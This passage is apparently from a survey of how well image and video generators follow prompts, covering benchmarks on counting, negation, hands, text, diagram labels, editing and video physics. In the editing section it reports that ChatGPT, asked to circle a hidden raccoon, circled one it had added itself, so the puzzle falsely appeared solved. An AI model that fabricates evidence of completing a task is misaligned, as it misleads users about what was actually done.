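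The first premise is plausible but unproven, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these prompts influenced training. The second is correct, and the third has good evidence. Marcus himself reports a success on a prompt outside the bet, which asked for a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. He considers GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2, and the disagreement is about how far the improvement extends.

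The stage prompt also asks for subjects that lack a part shown in almost every training picture, such as a one-armed person or a wheelless bicycle, whereas the bet's fox in lipstick is an ordinary fox with something added. All three errors Marcus lists in the first picture were wrong numbers of parts, and none was a property attached to the wrong character. GPT-4o might therefore have become good at binding properties to the right characters while remaining poor at drawing unusual bodies.

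On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that matching patterns and understanding are not fundamentally different. A model progresses from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He also acknowledges a case that counts against this view, in which GPT-4o failed to draw a fox that wore lipstick, held a red basketball under its arm, read a newspaper with a specified headline, and had a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. He admits that a capable person could follow a prompt of any length.

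Alexander tentatively compares the model to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, much as people can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads but need paper for longer ones. He expects the problem to go away when models can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt, and continue. The success of prompt rewriting partly supports his explanation, since it shows that some failures come from having to plan and draw at once. It doesn't settle whether deep enough pattern matching is understanding, which Marcus and Alexander could still disagree about even if they agreed on every picture.

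### Unusual bodies and missing parts

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who often works with Marcus, has repeated the same drawing tests over several years. For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025), he gave GPT-4o 17 prompts that he had last tried with ChatGPT in November 2024. If a picture was wrong, he described the fault and asked again, allowing up to three tries in total. This is more lenient than allowing a single attempt and closer to how people use the product.

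In November 2024, 11 of the 17 prompts failed after three tries. In July 2025, only four of those 11 failed, and most of the wrong pictures were much closer to the description. Among the seven that succeeded, a rabbit with four ears, a violin with no bridge and a white bicycle with green wheels came out right on the first try. At least two of the other successes needed corrections. A violin with flat metal strips for strings took all three tries.

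The four survivors were:

- an aeroplane with eagle's wings, which kept its ordinary wings as well;
- a coffee cup with many holes, which Davis rejected because the coffee would pour out;
- a white bicycle with orange pedals, on which the second pedal stayed hidden;
- a white bicycle with no wheels, which at first had a front wheel and a broken chain.

Davis added a new prompt for a bicycle, seen from any angle, with both pedals visible, and it also failed. The bicycle in the first image would have been impossible to pedal, and when he asked for a correct alignment, one of the pedals disappeared.

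Only the aeroplane clearly failed to match the words of the prompt on every try. The cup had many holes, but it couldn't have held coffee. After the first attempt at the wheelless bicycle, Davis's remaining complaint was about the chain, which his original prompt hadn't mentioned. These faults are real, but they concern how objects work more than how closely the model follows a description, which limits what the four failures show about binding.

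As with the bet, contamination could explain some of the progress, since Davis had published his earlier tests. Marcus tried to avoid this in 2025 by giving the first Nano Banana a slightly altered version of the rabbit prompt, and *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you* reports that it still had trouble. He made so few attempts, though, that the result could be bad luck.

A similar test from 2026 shows that image generators can still struggle to leave out a specified part. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, the blogger Will Keleher describes asking each new image generator for an art deco silhouette of a spider missing its left front leg. Nano Banana recently produced a spider with eight legs, along with text noting the mistake. Images 2.0 was the first to leave out a leg, but it left out the wrong one. When he asked for a correction, it produced a five-legged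 spider with a piece of leg floating beside it.

Keleher later added that someone with more experience of these models had produced the correct spider after a few attempts. The task has therefore met the weakest standard of "solved", which is a correct output at least once. It was still unsolved for an ordinary user who types the request and expects the correct leg to be missing.

### GenEval and its successors

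GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests simpler things with about 550 short prompts. Each describes one or two kinds of object with a colour, a position or a count from two to four. A program looks for the objects in the picture using a detector trained on a standard collection of photographs. The benchmark had saturated by December 2025, but the official scores did not show this.

Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. People accepted 96.7% of the pictures that the first Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) made from rewritten prompts, while the official program scored the same pictures at 82.1%. On the original prompts, the gap was larger, at 93.1% against 75.4%. The program's scores had closely matched people's judgements of models from 2022 and 2023, but newer models draw objects in ways that its detector doesn't recognise. In one example,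 it found no dining table in a good picture of a dining table, because tables in its training photographs usually have chairs or people around them.

*EPIC* (2026) later reported a similar result. GPT-5.5 reviewed the 227 pictures from EPIC's own system that GenEval's program had rejected, and judged 190 of them correct. Generating one or two everyday objects with the right colours and positions is therefore close to solved, even on a single attempt.

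Models do worse on longer descriptions. GenEval 2, a benchmark by Kamath and colleagues, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of the prompts.

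Those two numbers are consistent. A model that gets each atom right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, will get a three-atom prompt right about 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt about 20% of the time. The average over all eight lengths is 38%, close to the 35.8% that people measured. Much of the difficulty of long prompts may therefore come from small errors adding up. But errors are more common for some kinds of detail than others. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. Counts and verbs such as "chasing" were also weak points.

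GenEval 2 also provides the best evidence on Marcus's point about contamination. Its prompts combine objects, attributes and relations at random, and they were published after all eight models had come out, so developers can't have trained those models on the answers. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, matched every detail in 2.5% of the prompts. Nano Banana, from 2025, did so in 31.0%, without any prompt rewriting. This suggests that models have improved in their general ability to combine details. But the best models still failed on about two-thirds of the prompts, which supports Marcus's view that they hadn't mastered it.

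By September 2026, open models could do part of the benchmark reliably. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev scored at least 0.95 out of 1, averaged over four runs, on 150 of the 800 prompts (18.8%). A recent version of Qwen-Image did so on 11.6%. A training method that improves results on the remaining prompts will therefore look less effective than it is if researchers report only the average over all 800.

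### The leading models of 2026

The leading models now get most details right on hard descriptions of real scenes. Abdoli and colleagues had a language model rate about 7,000 descriptions of photographs for difficulty, then tested image models on 48 of the hardest. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, well ahead of Ideogram 3.0 at 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 at 63.3. Images could earn partial credit, so a score of 84.8 doesn't mean that 85% of them were fully correct. When asked for a car-shaped mailbox, FLUX.2 spelled the address correctly and drew four wheels, and it received half marks even though the mailbox didn't look like a car. Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 lost points mainly for wrong counts and malformed objects.

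Hu and colleagues made a much harder test, with 801 prompts designed to make the best models fail. One prompt is for a picture of a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each system passed overall and in two of the nine categories. "Quantity" covers large counts, exact ratios, angles and instrument readings, and "counterfactual" covers scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat.

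| System | Overall | Quantity | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 17.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

GPT-Image-1 is the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offers to developers, so the generator that passed all five of Alexander's prompts passed about one in twenty of these. OpenAI's score nearly tripled from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the low scores don't describe everyday use. They cite a strict score of 74.6% for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, an earlier test with prompts from subjects such as history, music and biology.

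OpenAI describes Images 2.5 more favourably, writing that the model is more likely to keep individual details "instead of drifting as instructions become more specific". This is consistent with the results, since the model did improve on its predecessor, but users could take it to mean that the model now follows detailed instructions reliably. In November, after Hu and colleagues had run their tests, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which it promises will generate images faster and edit them more precisely.

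The last row of the table comes from a different method, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page whose code drew the picture. A program can handle large counts because it can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, and it can calculate the angle of a compass needle. The pictures are less attractive, though. Another model rated visual quality on a ten-point scale and gave GPT-6 Astra's pictures 4.61 and GPT-Image-2.5's 5.51. Code may already be the better choice for a precise diagram, but it is a poor way to make something that looks like a photograph.

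Popularity is an unreliable guide to accuracy on such prompts. When Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, it led Nano Banana 2 by 242 points in the Image Arena's public vote, TNW reported, which under the usual Elo formula means people preferred its pictures about four times out of five. But GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, passed slightly fewer of Hu and colleagues' prompts than Nano Banana 2, and less than half as many as the older Nano Banana Pro. Hu and colleagues found that votes and accuracy mostly go together across all models, with Nano Banana Pro as an exception.

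The ranking also depends on the prompts. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reproduces scores from Qwen-Image-Bench, which uses requests from practical design work. GPT-Image-2 scored highest for matching the prompt, at 65.9, ahead of Nano Banana 2 at 62.4, Nano Banana Pro at 61.3 and GPT-Image-1 at 56.3.

### Counting and negation

Counting is hard for the models that grade pictures as well as for those that draw them. When Hu and colleagues put hard questions about a picture directly to a vision model, its answers agreed with people's only 68.4% of the time. When the model instead drew a box around each object and checked every box, and an ordinary program counted the boxes, agreement rose to 91.5%. They left out of the score any pictures where the model couldn't place the boxes reliably. Weaker generators produced more of these pictures, so their low scores may still be slightly too high.

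Relations between objects are also harder to depict correctly than the objects themselves. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), GPT-Image-1 scored 84.1 on prompts with several objects and 72.7 on prompts with several relations. Nano Banana scored 85.7 and 72.6.

Negation causes a different kind of error, because the prompt has to name what the picture must not show. Elfatairy and colleagues wrote 4,800 prompts in matched forms, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and generated 211,200 images with eleven open model configurations. The object had to appear in both cases, so a model couldn't pass by leaving it out. The models got 85.0% of images right when the prompt asked for a colour, but only 31.3% when it ruled one out.

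That is much worse than chance. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a model that picked one at random would avoid the forbidden colour nine times out of ten. The word "red" evidently makes a red cup more likely, and "non-" does too little to counteract it. For 41.5% of the requirements that the models failed in the study, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

The effect of negation varied between models and between kinds of statement. FLUX.2-dev scored highest on single positive statements, at 76.3%, but fell to 42.6% on negated ones. Janus-Pro-7B barely changed, from 55.2% to 54.8%, which gave it the highest score on negated statements. Negation made little difference to statements about whether two objects were near or far apart, with 45.8% correct for positive statements and 43.2% for negated ones. When a prompt combined two positive and two negated statements, no model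 got more than 8.4% of its images right.

Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's or Google's image models, which may do better. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly drew a violin with no bridge on its first try. With open models like those in the study, a user who wants a cup in any colour except red will usually get a better result by asking for a blue one.

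## Hands, written words, labels and edits in generated images

A picture can contain everything the prompt lists and still be unusable because of a sixth finger or a misspelt sign. Image generators were best known for these faults in 2022 and 2023. By late 2026 the leading models rarely misspelt English or Chinese and drew hands much better, but they still made mistakes with bodies touching each other and with labels on diagrams.

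### Hands

A hand has fourteen finger joints, so it can take a huge number of shapes, and photographs often hide some of the fingers behind a cup or another hand. A network trained on such pictures learns that a finger usually has another finger beside it, but this pattern doesn't limit the number of fingers to five.

Hands are also small. Stable Diffusion and many later generators work on a compressed version of the picture, in which each block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes a single cell. In a picture 1,024 pixels high that shows a standing adult from head to foot, a hand is only about 50 pixels wide, which leaves about six cells across for all its fingers.

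Higher resolution helps with the second problem, and training aimed at anatomy helps with the first. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) damaged one body part, such as a hand, in each of a set of anatomically correct pictures of people, then trained image models to prefer the intact versions. The two pictures in a pair are otherwise almost identical, so the model learns about anatomy rather than lighting or style. After training on over 10,000 pairs, the open model FLUX.1-dev made anatomical errors in 28.9% of its pictures, down from 41.7%, and the older SDXL made them in 76.4%, down from 87.3%. Another AI model judged the pictures, and its judgments matched people's 82% of the time.

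Error rates for more recent commercial models are harder to find and usually cover the whole body, not just the hands. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-Image-1 on 300 prompts for pictures of people, and its automated judge rejected 55% of the results. When checked against human labels, the judge found only 62% of anatomical faults, while about 90% of the faults it reported were real, so the true error rate may have been higher than 55%. Some models also avoided errors by leaving hands out of the picture, so the prompts had to state that the subject must be visible.

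People who look carefully find even more faults. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), participants examined 600 pictures that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX had made from complicated prompts. About half the pictures showed people or hands, and only 18 of these (about 6%) were judged faultless by most participants, compared with 136 (about 45%) of the pictures of objects and scenes. Participants could also object to an artificial-looking style, so these figures don't measure errors in hands alone. The study didn't include GPT-Image-2 or any Nano Banana models.

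Bodies that touch are especially difficult to generate. *MPIE-Bench* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked models to take people from separate photographs and show them embracing, carrying each other or wrestling. A program then fitted three-dimensional bodies to the people in each result and checked for body parts that belonged to none of them, such as an extra arm. On a scale from 0 (severe faults) to 1 (none), Nano Banana Pro scored 0.65, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.58, and FLUX.1 Kontext, an open model from 2025, scored 0.57. Either models have made little progress on this task, or the score isn't sensitive enough to show their progress. A general-purpose AI judge gave the strongest models 0.98 or 0.99 for how well they drew the interaction, so its scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

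A single hand in a common pose is much easier. In December 2026, Meow Apps (2026), a maker of website plugins, gave nine current models one attempt each at a close-up of a barista's hands pouring milk, and its write-up mentions no malformed hand. One picture per model is too few to show that the best models draw such hands reliably, though they may well do so. A realistic hand may still not have the exact pose a user needs. *SesaHand* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Nano Banana Pro a three-dimensional model of a hand to follow, and both produced realistic hands that didn't match it.

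### Written words

The text encoder of a typical image generator receives tokens rather than letters, and each token is only a number in a list. If "crankshaft" is split into "crank" and "shaft", those two numbers don't show which letters the word contains. The image network has to learn from pictures of writing which shapes go with which tokens. That works for words that appear on many signs, such as "stop", but much less well for an unusual surname.

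Text is also difficult because diffusion models work with continuous quantities, according to *UltraText Bench* (2026). For most objects, an approximate result is good enough. A slightly misshapen leaf is still a leaf, but one wrong digit changes a price or a telephone number.

One remedy is a character-aware encoder, which reads the text in smaller units. Glyph-ByT5, for example, reads bytes. Computers store each English letter as one byte, so the encoder receives the full spelling of every word. Other systems give the image network a visual guide. GlyphControl first sets the words in an ordinary font and passes that picture to the network. TextDiffuser plans the position of each character before the drawing starts, so an error in the plan will also appear in the image.

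Generating the image inside a language model helps in a different way. Language models also use tokens, but they train on so much text, including rhymes, abbreviations and typing errors, that they learn how most tokens are spelled. When the same network draws the picture, it can use this knowledge directly and refer back to the quoted words as it draws each piece.

The table compares two tests of text in pictures. Passages in LongText-Bench are mostly under 100 characters, according to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the source of the scores. The hardest English prompts in UltraText Bench average 2,387 characters, spread over about nine areas of the picture, such as the columns of a newspaper. The hardest Chinese prompts average 744 characters. All scores are out of 100.

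| Model | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese | UltraText hardest, English | UltraText hardest, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.6 | 61.9 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | not given | not given | 77.2 | 18.2 |
| HiDream-O1-Image (open) | 97.9 | 97.8 | 29.5 | 28.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 99.4 | 98.6 |

LongText-Bench is saturated for English, so it no longer shows large differences between models. HiDream-O1-Image slightly outscores GPT-Image-2 on it, but scores less than a third as much on UltraText's longest passages. On the hardest Chinese prompts, OpenAI's score rose from 18.2 with GPT-Image-1.5 (December 2025) to 98.6 with GPT-Image-2 (April 2026) at its low quality setting.

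These results are remarkable because long passages leave almost no room for error. To get all 2,387 characters right 95% of the time, a model could make only about one mistake per 46,500 characters. The scores are an AI judge's ratings, not counts of correct characters, so they don't prove that GPT-Image-2 is that accurate. The judge gave full marks on every measure to 83.6% of GPT-Image-2's pictures, including one of computer code with some degraded small characters. *UltraText Bench* doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people.

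Assessments of how well models render text in images went out of date quickly in 2026. In April, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) called text rendering the weakest skill of nearly every model, and in June *WeGenBench* (2026) still described dense text and non-English characters as a significant challenge. Such text remains a significant challenge for open models, the best of which scored 77.9 overall on UltraText Bench, but GPT-Image-2 scored 99.4.

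Meow Apps declared text "solved in 2026" after eight of the nine models it tested printed a complete recipe correctly on their only attempt. The ninth, the first Nano Banana from August 2025, left out the chicken and changed one tablespoon of oil to eight. In English and Chinese, the best models pass the published tests and seem close to reliable on each attempt. But Nano Banana Pro, which got the recipe right in December, had repeated a line of it in June, so a price list or dosage still needs proofreading.

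There is much less evidence for other scripts, since LongText-Bench and UltraText Bench cover only English and Chinese. *GlyphPrinter* (2026) introduced a test that adds Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and French, but it has only 370 items across seven languages. Eight of the nine models Meow Apps tested wrote the Japanese place names on a tourist map correctly. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) used Nano Banana Pro for a larger job, turning Japanese exam questions into pictures, but people had to check the results for errors and make some of the pictures by hand.

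### Labels that point to the right part

A correctly spelled label on a diagram can still be wrong, because its pointer line has to end on the part it names, which may be far from the text. A model can learn from textbook diagrams that names go around the edge and thin lines run inwards without learning where each line should go.

Spelling is a poor guide to whether a diagram is correct. *GenExam* (2025), which tests diagrams from school and university subjects, found near-perfect spelling in images by both GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, but Nano Banana Pro's images had more accurate and logically consistent content.

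In July 2026, US State Department staff explained new health agreements at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro using a map of Africa with the wrong name on every labelled country. A watermark showed that the map was made with OpenAI's tools, according to the Reuters report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *State Department Reportedly Presented AI-Generated Map That Mislabeled Every Labeled African Country* (2026). Pitsuriak's *The US State Department showed an incorrect map of Africa* reports that the map showed Nigeria, which has a long Atlantic coast, as landlocked. The department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had changed the slides in a hurry.

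Getting every country wrong is about what random guessing would produce. If someone placed each country's name on the map once, at random, one name on average would land in the right place, and about 37% of such maps would have none right. The map is therefore consistent with a model that could reproduce the names of African countries and the look of a labelled map, but didn't match each name to its place.

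*AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, used the map to argue that "picture labelling still goes badly wrong", and listed three similar cases from 2025 involving GPT-5. These cases show that the failure persists, but not how common it is. The reports of the map don't identify the model or the prompt, and a watermark from OpenAI's tools could come from an old model or a new one. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that the September model improves the accuracy and layout of infographics.

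Meow Apps also asked the nine models it tested for a cutaway diagram of an engine with eight labels, each pointing to the correct part. It described Nano Banana 2's labels as correct and GPT-Image-2.6's drawing as good enough for a textbook. The first Nano Banana labelled one part "Camchaft" and another "Exhaust rod", which is not an engine part. Current models can produce a correct labelled diagram, but there is no good evidence that they do so reliably. Wrong labels are harder to catch than misspelled ones, because a reader who needs the labels often can't tell whether they are right.

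### Edits that leave the rest alone

In 2023, ChatGPT users who asked for a small change to a picture usually got a different picture, because DALL-E 3 generated it from a new text description without the earlier image as input.

One remedy is inpainting, in which the user marks an area, the generator redraws only that area, and the software copies all the other pixels unchanged from the original. Inpainting doesn't suit a request such as "make it evening", which affects the whole scene.

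Newer models generate a complete new picture from the old one, so they have to learn to copy whatever the user didn't mention. Any copying error then becomes part of the input for the next edit. If a picture has 20 important details and each has a 99% chance of surviving an edit, all 20 will survive one edit about 82% of the time, but five edits only about 37% of the time.

OpenAI has made consistent editing a selling point of its latest image models. In September 2026, it wrote that Images 2.5 was better at changing only what the user asked for, and that earlier edits were "more likely to stay consistent" through a long conversation. It illustrated these claims with videos but gave no error rates. In November, OpenAI promised that Images 2.6 would keep characters, products and brand details the same from one round of edits to the next.

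Independent tests mostly cover single edits. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) tested the two models on four tasks, ranging from plain generation to combining several reference pictures. Neither model won all four, although the article calls GPT-Image-2.5 more versatile. Both can edit an existing picture and add elements from other pictures.

On the difficult scenes in *MPIE-Bench*, models carried out the requested action more reliably than they preserved the people. GPT-Image-2 scored 0.93 for following the instruction but 0.58 for keeping faces recognisable, and only 74% of its pictures had the right number of people. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93 and 0.50, and 71% of its pictures had the right number.

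Edits are also harder when they require specialist knowledge. On *GRADE* (2026), which tests edits based on academic subjects, Nano Banana Pro got 46.2% right, Nano Banana 2 got 39.6%, and GPT-Image-1.5 got 16.0%. The best open model got 2.7%. *GRADE* came out before GPT-Image-2, so OpenAI's current models may do much better.

An edit can also add something false that the request assumes is there. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026), a software developer, describes asking image models for crowded puzzle pictures with a hidden raccoon, which he couldn't find in some of the results. A reader gave ChatGPT one of those pictures and asked it to circle the raccoon in red. ChatGPT returned the picture with a circle around a raccoon that wasn't in the original. Anyone who saw only the edited version would think the puzzle had been solved.

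Image generators now routinely make a requested edit successfully, but it is unproven whether they can keep the rest of a picture intact over many rounds. Testers could check this by requesting a series of unrelated changes and counting, after each one, how many of the other details stayed the same.

### Drawing by writing code

A language model can write code that draws a picture instead of producing the pixels directly. The code might be SVG, a format that describes an image as a list of shapes, coordinates and pieces of text, or a web page that does the drawing. An ordinary browser then turns the code into an image.

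Drawing the image with code avoids several of the problems above. The browser draws letters from a font, so a word is misspelt only if the code misspells it. To label an engine, the program can use the same stored coordinates to draw the piston and to end the pointer line. For a map, it can take the borders and names from a single data file that already links each name to its country. Edits are also exact, because changing the colour of one label means changing one value in the code, and everything else stays the same after any number of edits.

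GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues' test of deliberately hard prompts, makes it possible to estimate how much the code itself contributes. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 and, separately, draw the pictures itself in code. The table shows the percentage of prompts each method passed. "Text" includes tasks like a page with twelve rhyming lines, and "symbols" covers circuits, molecules and sheet music.

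| Method | Text | Symbols | Quantity | Perspective and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 alone | 30.4 | 20.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing code | 62.5 | 42.3 | 31.6 | 28.2 |

Rewriting the prompt worked as well as writing code for tasks involving text. The hard part of those tasks was evidently deciding what to write, and once GPT-5.6 Sol had done that, GPT-Image-2.5 could draw the letters. Code still did clearly better on symbols. A circuit or a molecule depends on exact connections, which are easier to specify in a program than in a written description.

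Results on simpler text tests fit this explanation. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a system in which language models create pictures through code. With help from GPT-6, it scored 98.0 on the English part of LongText-Bench, slightly below SenseNova-U1.5's 98.8. Code offers no advantage when the task is only to copy a short text from the prompt.

Code doesn't guarantee a correct diagram either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of the symbol tasks, and a model that is wrong about where a part belongs will write code that puts the label in the wrong place. But a person or another program can check each coordinate and name in the code, which is much harder to do with a finished picture.

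## Generated video and interactive worlds

A generated video can have all the flaws of a picture, as well as errors over time, such as a cup vanishing, a face changing, or a lamp lighting before anyone touches the switch. By late 2026, the best generators made short clips whose individual frames usually looked real. But when researchers asked for simple everyday events, even the best model tested showed the event correctly and with believable physics less than half the time.

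### From the spaghetti clip to Seedance 2.5

In March 2023, a Reddit user posted a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, made with an open model called ModelScope. The face kept changing shape, and strands of pasta appeared and disappeared around the mouth. People have repeated the prompt with new models ever since. OpenAI's Sora, first shown in February 2024, produced clips of up to a minute in which people and places mostly stayed the same. Google's Veo 3 added speech and sound effects in May 2025. In one Veo 3 remake of the spaghetti scene, the man looked real, but the pasta made a crunching sound as he ate it. Veo 3.1 followed in October 2025.

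The Chinese company ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model makes up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass, and users can extend the result several times. *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, a hands-on test on the Chinese business site TMTPost, puts the previous limit at 15 seconds. The testers found the new clips longer and steadier, but still weak on details.

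### How a generator makes video and sound

Most video generators are diffusion models that remove noise from a block of space and time instead of a flat picture. O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, describe how the open model Wan2.2 does this. It produces 81 frames, enough for five seconds at 16 frames a second. A compression network keeps the first frame separate and squeezes each later group of four frames into one, while also shrinking the height and width:

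compressed frames = 1 + 80 ÷ 4 = 21

At each step, the network processes the whole 21-layer block at once and can relate any part of it to any other, so a shirt in the last second can match the shirt in the first. A decoder then expands the finished block into ordinary frames. To animate a photograph, the program uses it as the first frame, fills the other frames with grey, and adds a mask marking which frame is real.

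A second model can generate sound from a finished silent clip. In joint generation, the program compresses the sound into its own pieces, and one network produces sound and picture together. Each can then influence the other during generation, which helps the thud of a footstep coincide with the step on screen. Seedance 2.5 uses joint generation.

None of this ensures that the right thing happens in the clip. Training rewards a small average error over the whole block, most of which is surfaces and background. The moment when a finger meets a button is a very small part of the block, so a model can score well in training and still get that moment wrong. Many quality measures share this weakness. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that they work mostly frame by frame, so a clip can get high marks when every frame is plausible but the sequence is impossible.

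The network may also be limited in how long a chain of causes it can follow. In a row of dominoes, the tenth falls only if the ninth does, which falls only if the eighth does. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a theoretical result that extra rounds of noise removal don't let a diffusion model work through longer chains of dependent steps. The number of layers in its network sets the limit, regardless of the clip's length. They suggest this limit as one reason for physical errors, and it would apply even to a model that had learned perfectly how one domino knocks over the next.

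### Realism, consistency, action and physics

"Good video" therefore covers at least four capabilities: making realistic frames, keeping things consistent over time, showing the requested action, and obeying physics. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored six generators on measures that roughly separate these capabilities. It used 600 pairs of prompts, each with a text-only version and a version that adds a starting picture. The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the models on the text-only prompts.

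| What the score covers | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 92.2 | 88.0 | 73.1 |
| Sensible behaviour and causes | 83.3 | 79.3 | 53.6 |
| Picture quality and smoothness | 68.4 | 55.4 | 68.1 |
| Shape, depth and scale | 52.2 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
| Materials, light and heat | 47.2 | 30.8 | 18.1 |
| Motion and persistence of objects | 55.6 | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| Forces, momentum and energy | 30.0 | 25.3 | 20.5 |

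Of PVBench's 25 physical measures, 17 are purely numerical, and the rest rely partly or wholly on an AI judge. A dropped ball, for example, falls about 1.2 metres in the first half-second and 4.9 metres in the first second, so a program can check its fall by tracking the ball and estimating distances. PVBench uses chosen thresholds to turn measurements into marks, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of collisions were correct. Errors in the tracking software could also lower the scores. The ranking of topics is more informative than the scores themselves, and forces, momentum and energy came last or nearly last for every model.

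Realistic frames are the closest of the four to being solved. Short clips of familiar scenes now fool many viewers, though realism drops when the scene is unusual. Wan2.2 almost equals Seedance 2.5 on picture quality but scores 30 points lower on sensible behaviour, so a viewer who judged them on picture quality alone would miss most of the difference.

Consistency has improved greatly since the spaghetti clip, but it still isn't reliable. Seedance 2.5 can keep a scene going for 30 seconds, yet all six models score within five points of each other on motion and persistence in PVBench. Either the newer models have improved little on these measures or the benchmark can't detect the improvement.

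Showing the requested action is probably further from solved than Seedance 2.5's score of 92.2 for following the prompt suggests. Most of that score came from an AI judge, and stricter checking by people gives a much lower figure.

### PhyRubric

*PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten video generators on 245 captions. Each caption describes one everyday event that fits into about five seconds and states its result, such as someone turning the switch on a desk lamp and the lamp lighting. The events come from mechanics, optics, heat, electricity and acoustics. The test ignores the soundtrack, so acoustics covers only the visible effects of sound, such as water rippling beside a loudspeaker.

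Before any model made a video, language models drafted a checklist for each caption and people corrected it. An AI agent then gave a first verdict on every item, and human annotators checked each verdict against the video. Two scores follow from the verdicts by fixed rules. Semantic adherence measures whether the clip shows what the caption describes:

- 5: every item passes.
- 4: only secondary details fail.
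- 3: one main object or event fails.
- 2: two or more main objects or events fail.
- 1: the clip has nothing to do with the caption.

The physical commonsense score is 5 if no physics item fails. Otherwise the worst failure sets a cap. The cap is 1 for a fatal failure, such as one solid object passing through another, and 2 if the central interaction goes wrong. It is 3 for a major failure elsewhere, such as a lamp that lights while the desk beneath it stays dark, and 4 for a minor flaw, such as a drifting colour. If h failures are major or worse, then

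physics score = max(1, lowest cap − max(0, h − 1))

A clip with one major failure scores 3, and a clip with two scores 2. The joint score is the percentage of all clips that score at least 4 on both scales. The table shows the joint score for every model, with the average across the five subjects in the last column.

| Generator | Mechanics | Optics | Heat | Electricity | Acoustics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
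| Seedance 2.5 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 44.2 |
| Veo 3.1 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 15.0 | 36.2 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 14.7 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Wan2.2-T2V-A14B | 21.3 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B | 13.9 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| LTX-2.3-22B | 17.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 9.3 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
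| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 5.6 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 1.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The first two models are commercial and the other eight are open. Each made one clip per caption, so the joint score estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

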